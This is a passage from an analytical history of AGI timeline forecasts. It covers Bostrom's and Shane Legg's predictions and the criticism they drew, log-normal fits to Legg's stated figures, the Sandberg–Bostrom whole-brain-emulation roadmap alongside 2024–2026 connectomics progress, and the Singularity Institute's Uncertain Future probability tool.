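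The upper end of his range, however, had become less secure. That May the Swiss institute EPFL and IBM had launched the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in great detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, some 200 times his upper estimate. (Scaling the project's 2.3 × 10^13 ops up to his own figure of 10^11 neurons gives a number ten times higher.) If the project succeeded, he wrote, it would give hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing power that human intelligence requires. The true requirement could still be far lower.

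In the last postscript, dated 12 March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the words "the case for" deliberately and had not meant to deny that someone could also make a case against. Taking everything into account, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

An estimate below 50% is compatible with the paper's argument, which needed both hardware and software to be ready. Bostrom had called the hardware "likely" and the software only "not implausible". If, for example, the hardware had a 90% chance of being ready in time, the software had a 50% chance, and the two were independent, the chance of both being ready would be 45%. The wording of the first version also supports him, since he had said there that he would only "outline the case". But he had put no probability on superintelligence in the original paper, so readers can't tell whether he would have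 given the same answer in 1998. He also didn't say how far below 50% his estimate was, and a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2033 would justify very different plans from a 5% chance.

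## Shane Legg's probability distribution centred on the 2020s

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009) named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. His mean was 2028, and he gave a 90% probability to the years from 2018 to 2036. His forecast was much bolder than Bostrom's from twenty-one months earlier, which put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

Legg had been predicting 2025 for ten years, but this was his first attempt to record his uncertainty. He explained that the mean was later than 2025 because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported the whole range that same month, but its headline ended in "2025!"

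Legg finished a PhD thesis on mathematical models of superintelligent machines in 2008 and won a 10,000 Canadian dollar prize from the Singularity Institute. By the end of 2009 he was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. Unlike most other forecasters, he worked among scientists whose progress he was trying to predict.

### Supercomputers, rewards and the cortex

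Legg's argument began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years, measured in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second, roughly equivalent to ops). He predicted about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and about 10^20 before 2030, even if progress slowed a little after 2020. That hundredfold rise in ten years would mean a doubling about every eighteen months. He noted that people had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that such growth could not last another decade.

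Legg did not estimate the brain's computing power, but 10^18 is ten times the upper estimate in Bostrom's 1998 paper and 10,000 times Moravec's. These comparisons would be misleading if the brain used quantum effects to compute. When he asked a quantum physicist at his university about recent claims that it does, the physicist thought they depended on assumptions that almost everyone in the field rejects.

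Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would still help, because researchers could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

Legg looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. He thought the brain resembled a sensible AGI design, with a system for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The brain seems to use temporal difference learning, in which the learner corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one, without waiting for the final result. For example, a chess player who thinks she has an even chance of winning, and one move later thinks she has a 70% chance, can already raise her estimate of the earlier position.

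Leading researchers told Legg that they already had a good idea of how reinforcement learning worked in the brain and would understand it within ten years. Many people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but the brain, the only general intelligence known to work, was using it. Legg valued such discoveries as hints, each of which he thought greatly narrowed the search for a working design. If every hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten hints leave about one in a thousand.

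That helps only if the hints concern the parts nobody understands. One commenter had read a fair number of neuroscience papers the year before, found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI, and saw no timeline for when things would become clearer.

Legg agreed that the cortex was the hardest part. He expected neuroscientists' work on it to be of little use to AGI designers for at least five years. More detailed wiring diagrams were coming, but he did not think wiring alone explained much. He had more hope for machine learning, and guessed that within ten years researchers would develop models good enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI. Such models would build abstract concepts out of simpler ones and predict how things change over time. His candidates included deep belief networks, which learn one layer of features at a time from raw data.

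The forecast depends mostly on this guess. Legg had good data on supercomputers and expert opinion on reinforcement learning, but for the cortex he had only a list of promising methods and a round number. Bostrom's fifteen years for neuroscience had been a similar guess. Legg also did not explain how long it would take to combine the parts. If they were all ready by 2020, a date of 2025 leaves about five years. He told another commenter, who had listed steps towards AGI, that there were "serious mountains to be climbed" in the technical details.

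### A date older than its reasons

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said he had formed his forecast around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book had persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use more of both more valuable, so people would look for them, and that better algorithms would in turn attract more investment in computers and data. He calculated that in the 2020s it should be possible to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

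This older argument explains the choice of decade better than the 2009 post does, because it ties AGI to a threshold whose date can be estimated from a trend. It also shows that the neuroscience Legg learned in 2009 gave him new reasons for a year he had already chosen. The Singularity Institute had similarly kept its date of about 2010 after replacing its entire plan.

### Carl Shulman's objection

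Carl Shulman, who did research for the Singularity Institute, wrote the first comment on the post. He asked whether most people as clever as Legg, and as well informed about AI and neuroscience, would put nearly all their probability in the same few years. He thought they would not, and that Legg therefore needed a good explanation of why they disagreed to be 90% confident in an eighteen-year window.

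Suppose the sceptics give the years from 2018 to 2036 a 20% probability, and Legg thinks they are as likely as he is to have read the evidence correctly. His overall probability for those years should then be 55%, halfway between his own 90% and their 20%. To stay at 90%, he would have to give the sceptics almost no weight.

Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, were interested in using it for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly the same estimates as he did. He admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias", both in whom he asked and in who studies all these subjects. This bias weakens his reply considerably, because someone who thought AGI was a century away would have little reason to study how neuroscience could help build it, so most doubters would not have been in the group he asked.

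Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, as a counterexample. Tenenbaum disagreed very strongly with Legg's estimates, especially the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help with AGI. When Shulman asked how much exposure Legg had had to the field, he said not a lot, and that a few example papers had struck him as speculative, "almost like philosophy", so Shulman did not get the good explanation he had asked for.

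### Tim Tyler's curve

Another commenter, Tim Tyler, noted that he and Legg seemed to agree to the year. In October 2008, Tyler had published his own roughly bell-shaped curve, with a peak around 2025 and a fairly wide spread, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay with the same title as Bostrom's paper. But Tyler's curve forecast the arrival of superintelligence, which he expected soon after the human-level AI that Legg was forecasting.

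Tyler used Moravec's comparison with the retina, among other studies, to estimate that supercomputers would match the brain around 2010 and desktop computers around 2020. He treated these as the earliest possible dates, because software usually lags behind hardware. He did not think anyone could predict when the software would arrive from the time evolution took to produce the brain, since humans may owe their existence to a series of lucky accidents. He preferred to track machines' scores on intelligence tests over time, and thought the board game Go was the best single test.

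He did not show how progress at Go led to 2025, but he reprinted a 1997 survey in which 29 Go programmers and players guessed when a program would become world champion. Their answers ranged from 2005 to 3000, with a median of 2097, and one gave no date. AlphaGo, a program from Legg's company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Only four of the 29 had named a year before 2016. The survey supports Shulman's point that experts disagree widely, but it also shows that most of them can be wrong in the same direction.

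### The log-normal curve

Legg later described his forecast as log-normal. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve, so the waiting time itself can't be negative and has a long tail of late dates. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, then

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

Legg did not give a year from which to start counting, so this report assumes the start of 2010, just after his post. The mode is then 15 years away and the mean 18. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is 16.9 years away, near the end of 2026.

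Leaving out 5% of the probability on each side gives a 90% interval from about 2019 to 2040, which ends four years later than the one Legg stated. He may have meant the shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability, which for this curve runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, close to his figures. That interval leaves about 8% of the probability for later years and 2% for earlier ones.

The choice of starting year affects the range more than the median. Counting from the start of 2000 still puts the median near the end of 2026, but widens the interval to about 2017 to 2042.

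Legg's curve starting in 2010 implies a chance of about 84% that human-level AGI would arrive by the end of 2033, while Bostrom gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by that year. Unless Bostrom expected a long delay between the two events, he and Legg disagreed a great deal.

Legg gave different numbers in a 2011 interview for LessWrong. Asked for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. These dates are 8, 18 and 40 years from the start of 2010. Each interval is about 2.2 times the one before, which fits a log-normal curve almost perfectly, but with a σ of about 0.63 instead of 0.35. The table compares the two curves.

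| | Forecast of December 2009 | Interview of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | Late 2020 | 2018 (stated) |
| Mode | 2025 (stated) | About 2022 |
| Median | End of 2026 | 2028 (stated) |
| Mean | 2028 (stated) | About 2032 |
| 90% chance by | Mid-2036 | 2050 (stated) |

The interview answers are much less confident, as Shulman's objection suggests they should be. But on 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided that nothing like a nuclear war happened. The two sets of numbers are inconsistent. He may have given the interviewer his mean as the year of even odds, and widened the range without working out how this changed the mode.

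On the same day, he also said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. LessWrong readers later suggested that DeepMind's Gato fitted this description, but it did not appear until 2022.

### What the date meant for safety

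On 31 October 2009, two months before his post, Legg gave a talk to about fifty people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009) described its final slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at 10^15 FLOPS, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. A program just short of human level might suddenly become superintelligent, and there would be no practical theory of how to make such an AI Friendly.

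Legg hoped Tenenbaum was right because a later date would leave more time for safety research. Wood thought it would be reckless to count on a delay. He also thought it would be very hard to shift research towards Friendly AI, because so many groups were working independently in different countries.

In the 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and did not think anybody had a good estimate. He had no trend to extrapolate for the risk, as he did for the arrival of human-level AI, where he was willing to name a year by which he was 90% confident it would happen.

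Legg expected that the people who built a human-level AI would first scale it up, and that the AI would begin improving itself only after that. He thought this self-improvement might go very fast or might bring diminishing returns. He doubted that anyone could make AI provably safe in advance, because researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. He thought the problem needed much more money, but that the larger obstacle was cultural, since few people took AGI seriously. He also worried that once they did, governments or large companies might secretly panic and start an arms race.

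### Restatements from 2022 to 2026

Legg has kept roughly the same date ever since. In *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, he said he had always felt that the chance was about even by "somewhere around 2030-ish". In 2023 he told Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and would not be surprised if it took longer. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he guessed that "minimal AGI" was about two years away. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that he put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected "full AGI" three to six years after that.

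Legg's 2009 post had referred only to "roughly human level AGI". He had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel as the name of a field of research, and he said on the podcast that he perhaps should have defined it. He learned years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and war.

Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including inventing new theories in physics. He proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The AI would first have to match typical human performance on each of perhaps thousands of tasks. A team of people would then spend a month or two looking for any ordinary mental task it failed, and could examine its inner workings. A single failure would disqualify the AI. In December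 2025 Legg said that AI systems still had trouble learning new skills over a long period and counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

Legg's date has hardly moved if in 2009 he meant something like minimal AGI, but it has moved later, to between about 2031 and 2034, if he meant the full range of human ability.

Even if Legg's date has not moved, he has become more optimistic about the years ahead than his earlier forecast implied. On the log-normal curve that starts in 2010, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance that it arrives in the next three years is only about a third, and the year of even odds moves to 2030. In December 2025, Legg still gave 50% by 2028. The lower bar of minimal AGI may explain part of the difference. He had also told Patel that large language models had changed something fundamental and that he saw no big obstacles left.

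In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Legg as one of three directors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is closer to what Legg calls full AGI. His own forecast was still for minimal AGI, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of his interview with the Financial Times, states that he was keeping to a 50% chance by 2028.

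By then OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both declared that AGI was already here, citing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Legg had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny that AGI had arrived when it did, but he thought these declarations were premature and doubted that the model met even OpenAI's own definition.

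## Estimates of when a human brain could be emulated

Legg looked to neuroscience for ideas about how to design an AI. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would make a design unnecessary, because an accurate copy of a person's brain would be as intelligent as the original even if nobody could explain how intelligence works.

The date of brain emulation looked easier to estimate than the date of AI. Nobody could measure how far AI research was from success, because nobody knew what was missing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought emulation was different because it had a well-defined goal that people could apparently reach by extending existing technology. Their report, *Whole Brain Emulation*, included date calculations for several levels of detail, whereas Yudkowsky's 2000 plan had put uploading at 2040 without showing a calculation.

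Their roadmap grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007. The participants included Hanson, Eugene Leitl from the Extropians list and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who also worked on nanotechnology. In 1989 Merkle had predicted that a complete analysis of the connections between cells in a human brain was only a few decades away.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

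In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy* magazine, Hanson (1994) compared uploading to porting software to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can do this without understanding the program. In the brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small parts such as cells and synapses. Researchers would have to learn how each part responds to signals from its neighbours and how the parts connect, but not why the whole can think.

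Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a simulation, which matches the outward results of the original, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

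The approach assumes that an emulation can leave out the finest details of the brain. A programmer emulating an old computer can copy what happens to its bits and ignore the individual electrons. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that brains had a similar cut-off, perhaps at the synapse, where a simple model of its effect on signals could replace the detailed chemistry. They called this "scale separation" and acknowledged that emulation would be infeasible without it.

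### Scanning, translation and simulation

The roadmap divided the work into three capabilities. For scanning, laboratories would chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each one, most likely with electron microscopes. Most workshop participants thought the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide or less.

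Translation turns the images into a model. Software would line up the slices, trace each neuron from one slice to the next, find the synapses and estimate how every cell and synapse behaves. The last step is the hardest, because an electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but little of the chemistry that helps determine its strength.

Simulating a brain would require a fast computer with enough memory and fast links between its processors. The emulated brain would also need a real or virtual body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation or movement start to lose mental abilities within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that several hundred trillion operations per second would be enough to render a convincing virtual world, a tiny fraction of their estimate for the brain itself.

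### Computing needs at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. The table gives the eight for which they estimated the computing power needed. Each year is the earliest in which a $1 million computer would be powerful enough, assuming that Moore's law continues.

| Level and what the model tracks | Ops | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend | Memory in terabytes | Year for memory |
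|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 | 50 | By 2008 |
| 4. Individual neurons and their firing | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6. Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 10^6 | 2029 |
| 7. Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 | 10^7 | 2034 |
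| 8. Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 | 10^8 | 2038 |
| 9. Also the locations of those complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 | 10^9 | 2043 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2069 |

The two sets of years for computing power come from different trends. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

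At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments, each with its own voltage and chemical state. Updating every compartment 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update, takes

10^15 × 10^4 × 10^3 = 10^22 ops.

In May 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, had just passed 10^15 operations per second. Reaching 10^22 required seven more tenfold increases. At 3.7 years each, these would take about 26 years, giving a date of 2033.

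However, Roadrunner cost about $100 million, not $1 million. By the roadmap's own price formula, $1 million bought only about 10^13 ops of supercomputing in 2008, which leaves nine tenfold steps and moves the date to 2041. The ordinary computer column does start from what $1 million could buy, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Level 4 also contains an arithmetic error, since its inputs of 10^15 connections, 1,000 updates a second and 10 operations per update multiply to 10^19 ops. Correcting this moves the two dates to about 2022 and 2049.

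These errors matter less than the choice of level of detail. Moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing power required by ten million, which adds 25 years on one trend and 45 on the other. Level 5 alone needs 100,000 times as many ops as Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain in 1998. Much of this computing power is needed because an emulation has to reproduce the cells when nobody knows what a group of neurons computes. If that were known, a short program could replace the group.

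To address the uncertainty, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the workshop participants, most of whom favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but that later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5 once researchers knew what to leave out. Across levels 4 to 6 and both trends, the estimates range from 2019 to 2087.

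The roadmap concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. This fits the supercomputer trend, but on the ordinary computer trend a project with $1 million would have to wait until 2068, and a project would need about $1 billion to be ready by 2049.

### The expected bottleneck

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles to emulation were the computing power needed to run a brain in real time and the money needed for large automated scanning centres. They expected microscopes to need only modest improvement. They called for a "research push" on inferring how neurons and synapses behave, and expected neuroscience models and computers to keep improving much as usual.

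The calculated years, such as 2033, are therefore estimates only of when the hardware might be ready to run an emulation, not of whether an emulation would exist by then. Games, business and science were already paying for faster computers, so that trend was the easiest to extrapolate. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that the work specific to emulation, such as identifying synapses automatically and working out their properties, was the hardest to forecast because few people were doing it and it had little funding.

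They also asked how much warning people would get. If computing power was the last piece to arrive, researchers would emulate larger and larger animals as computers improved, and human emulation would not come as a surprise. If the last piece was neuroscience, computers might already be fast enough for a human brain, and progress from emulating simple animals to emulating people could be sudden. If the limit was scanning capacity, the date would depend mostly on how much people were willing to spend.

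### Hanson's case for uploads first

The main argument of Hanson's 1994 article was conditional and appeared under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard". He reasoned that the brain is one of the most complex systems known, so designing an equally capable mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If so, computers could match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. Uploading would need a good model of the brain's small parts, which seemed a more limited task than understanding how those parts produce thought.

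Hanson also expected uploading to spread quickly once it worked. An upload could do paid work, and the upload or its owner could copy it, with all its training, as fast as factories could build the hardware. Investors would therefore have a strong reason to fund the first uploads. He expected a sharp transition, in which the number of uploads grew enormously and wages fell.

Hanson kept to this view but did not expect emulation soon. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he wrote that it would require cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans and signal-processing models of every kind of brain cell. He said that none of these was good enough yet, but that all probably would be "within roughly a century".

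Critics replied that partial knowledge of the brain would lead to AI before uploads. Neuroscientists can't copy a brain until they know which details matter, and AI designers could use that knowledge as soon as neuroscientists found it. A computer powerful enough to run an upload would also let AI researchers test many designs by trial and error. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged this possibility, noting that a good model of the cortex's circuits and learning rules might serve as a general learning system.

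An upload also has to be nearly complete to be useful. Hanson himself thought that a copy with small faults, such as poor hormonal regulation of emotions, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. But an AI designer could use one good learning rule from the brain without copying anything else. Legg assumed this kind of borrowing in his forecast.

Whether AI or uploads would come first depends on where human intelligence comes from. If it comes mostly from a few general learning rules, as Bostrom suspected in 1998, neuroscientists would probably find them while working toward an upload, and AI would arrive first. If it depends on a lot of intricate wiring, an upload would copy it all without anyone having to understand it, and Hanson's view that uploads would come first becomes more plausible.

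### Hoping for uploads

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), Anna Salamon reported an informal poll of participants in a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Almost all of them, including Yudkowsky and Hanson, hoped that emulation would come before AGI, as Hanson expected. The exceptions were people working on AGI themselves.

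Uploading was appealing because an accurate upload would start with a human's feelings and upbringing, while an AI designed from scratch might have any goals. But participants feared that the research needed for uploading would first produce AI loosely based on the brain, without human feelings or upbringing. The argument about whether emulation or AI would come first therefore became one about whether to speed up emulation.

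A 2011 workshop considered whether humanity should accelerate emulation technology, and its participants' best guess was that it should not. They thought that doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that this would probably lower the chance of a good outcome. LessWrong users discussed the conclusion in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, where one reader asked whether the same reasoning applied to other AI research.

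### Brain maps in 2025 and 2026

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that computers could already simulate the brains of many invertebrates, including fruit flies, and they saw no obstacle to attempting such an emulation. For small animals at least, computing power was not the bottleneck, and mapping the brain took much longer. FlyWire, a project that combined AI with volunteers and expert proofreaders, published the wiring of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons, in October 2024.

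On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research centre. It is the largest brain map so far and contains about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre, which is 0.2% of the brain and contains about 120,000 neurons. The largest from a human is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. More than three decades after Merkle's prediction, researchers are still far from a complete human map.

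The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, mainly because AI now does much of the tracing. Even at $100 each, mapping 10^11 human neurons would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), at least twice the one zettabyte that Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated for a full scan.

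### From a map to a working copy

A map of the connections between neurons leaves out much of what an emulation needs. It shows how many synapses join two neurons but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take, or how each neuron responds electrically (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly brain despite these gaps, giving every neuron the same properties and adjusting a single number by trial and error until the model produced sensible behavior. The model correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond, which is impressive for such a crude method but far from copying an individual fly.

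Mineault was responding to a wave of videos in which the new male fly map appeared to play computer games. One showed a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, and its creator said the fly had learned a single track and couldn't play others. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault wrote. He considered getting an intact fly map to turn sensation into movement and back again to be an unsolved research problem.

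Convincing behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the training supplied the ability to walk.

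Researchers could fill in the missing properties by recording a living brain's activity and fitting the model to it. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each signal. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future. The remaining option is to infer the properties from preserved tissue, which is still an unsolved problem. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how to do this in worms, young fish and flies, where scientists can check each inference against recordings.

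Computing power is less of an obstacle than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models of a mouse's neurons need about 10^14 ops and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One top AI chip of 2025 could do the arithmetic, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model would take four to seven chips that constantly exchange signals. At the scale of a mammal's brain, memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits.

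The same team estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for the technology as 2064. AI has meanwhile advanced much further than emulation, so critics of Hanson's prediction that emulation would come first look right, though their explanation was mostly wrong. Developers built today's leading models by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without needing a detailed map of a brain.

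## The move from dates to wide uncertainty, 2003 to 2012

Wide date ranges became common in the early AI safety community after about 2003. Sandberg and Bostrom's calculations for brain emulation gave dates from 2019 to 2087. Yudkowsky, who had once imagined the day and hour of the Singularity, stopped naming even a decade, and the Singularity Institute published a web tool that asked visitors for probabilities instead of a year.

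### Yudkowsky disowns his early dates

On his website, Yudkowsky told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. This disclaimer covers the essay with three dates, the plan with its 2010 target and the Institute's guess of 2008 or 2010, but not his message of January 2002, which repeated the forecast of 2005 to 2020. Because he rejected everything at once, readers can't tell what he thought was wrong with any particular date.

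Yudkowsky's later statements were much vaguer. The Institute's *Singularity FAQ* apparently gave his expectation as "by 2060", judging from a reader's complaint that the event he had in mind bore little resemblance to the one Kurzweil predicted for 2045. In the draft of a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky put his median at about 2035 and Carl Shulman's at about 2080, and wrote that neither of them could time the event to the decade. When a reader asked for the calculation behind 2035, Yudkowsky suggested taking the years out, because he thought trying to time the intelligence explosion was largely a distraction.

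He gave his reasons in a later interview with the science writer Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The only threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software could strongly improve itself. He said nobody had a graph of progress towards it or knew where it was, except that it should not be far above human level, since humans can do computer science. The date was therefore not "known to be near, nor known to be far", and he thought the right response to this ignorance was a wide interval.

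Someone with a median of 2035 can still be very uncertain, giving a good deal of probability to both the 2020s and the 2080s.

### Why the date may be unknowable

People can extrapolate a trend to a date if they can measure progress and know what level they need to reach. Computer speed is easy to measure, and estimates of the brain's computing power at least suggest a level. AI software had no such measure and no known level to reach. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute described the difference as one between grind and insight. They wrote that grind is what hard work and money can achieve, and that people forecast it fairly well. Even release dates for video games, which take a lot of creative work, are rarely wildly wrong.

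The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, served as an example of how hard it is to predict insights. Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, but seldom tried to guess when somebody would prove it. AI researchers were in a worse position because they didn't know which ideas they were missing.

Armstrong and Sotala thought the date would be easier to predict in one case, if any one of several insights could lead to AI. If each insight has a 2% chance of being found in any given year, the median wait is 34 years with one route but only seven with five. Forecasters would need good reason to think the extra routes exist, though. If AI requires all five insights, the median wait is much longer than 34 years.

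AI forecasters also had no way to learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts they learn to recognize a 70% chance. Human-level AI had never been built, so experience in AI research gave no one practice at predicting its arrival.

This argument doesn't imply that AI is distant, because someone who doesn't know what is missing can't rule out that a single good idea would be enough. It counts against Lias's "2520" as much as against Yudkowsky's 2008, and also against Legg's 90% confidence in an eighteen-year window.

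### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute tried to express this attitude in numbers with a web tool, The Uncertain Future. Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and five others wrote most of it in the summer of 2008, and the Institute announced it on 12 December 2009, the same month Legg published his forecast.

The tool split the question of when human-level AI would arrive into four parts, listed in The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*. Users first estimated the probability that human-level AI was possible at all. They then estimated how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how a nuclear war or other catastrophe would interrupt the work, and how much enhancing the human brain might speed it up. Each part required separate judgements, such as how long Moore's law would last and how much computing power a model of the brain would need. Users gave a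 probability distribution for each and could look at experts' estimates before choosing.

The program combined the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a model in which the state of some variables affects how likely others are to change at each moment. For example, a nuclear war in the model lowers the chance that anyone invents AI in the following years. Each run of the model produces one possible history, and many runs together show how the probability is spread across the years.

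Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues wrote the paper behind the tool, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009). They thought the best-known futurists each told a single story, and that a detailed story seems more likely than it is. Yudkowsky gave Horgan an example from a 1982 forecasting congress. One group of experts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union than another group gave to the break alone. The two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone.

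A story about AI can easily lead to the same mistake. If it depends on five independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has a 33% chance. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users' "mainline" scenario turned out to have less than half of their total probability. They warned that policymakers who plan for the main story neglect the "everything else" category, which contains the events that could blindside them. The researchers therefore wanted heavy-tailed distributions, which keep a substantial probability on very early and very late dates.

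Uncertainties also add up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the computing power required could be off by a factor of 100, the efficiency of the software by a factor of 10 and the available money by a factor of 3. If these are standard deviations of independent errors and computing power doubles every eighteen months, the 90% interval for the date is about 37 years wide, twice as wide as Legg's. This calculation leaves out any doubt about Moore's law, missing ideas or wars.

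The tool had flaws that made its results narrower than its makers wanted. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges the main one, which is that the model treated all of a user's errors as independent, but someone who is too optimistic about one technology is probably too optimistic about the others. If the three errors above always went in the same direction, the interval would grow from 37 years to 57.

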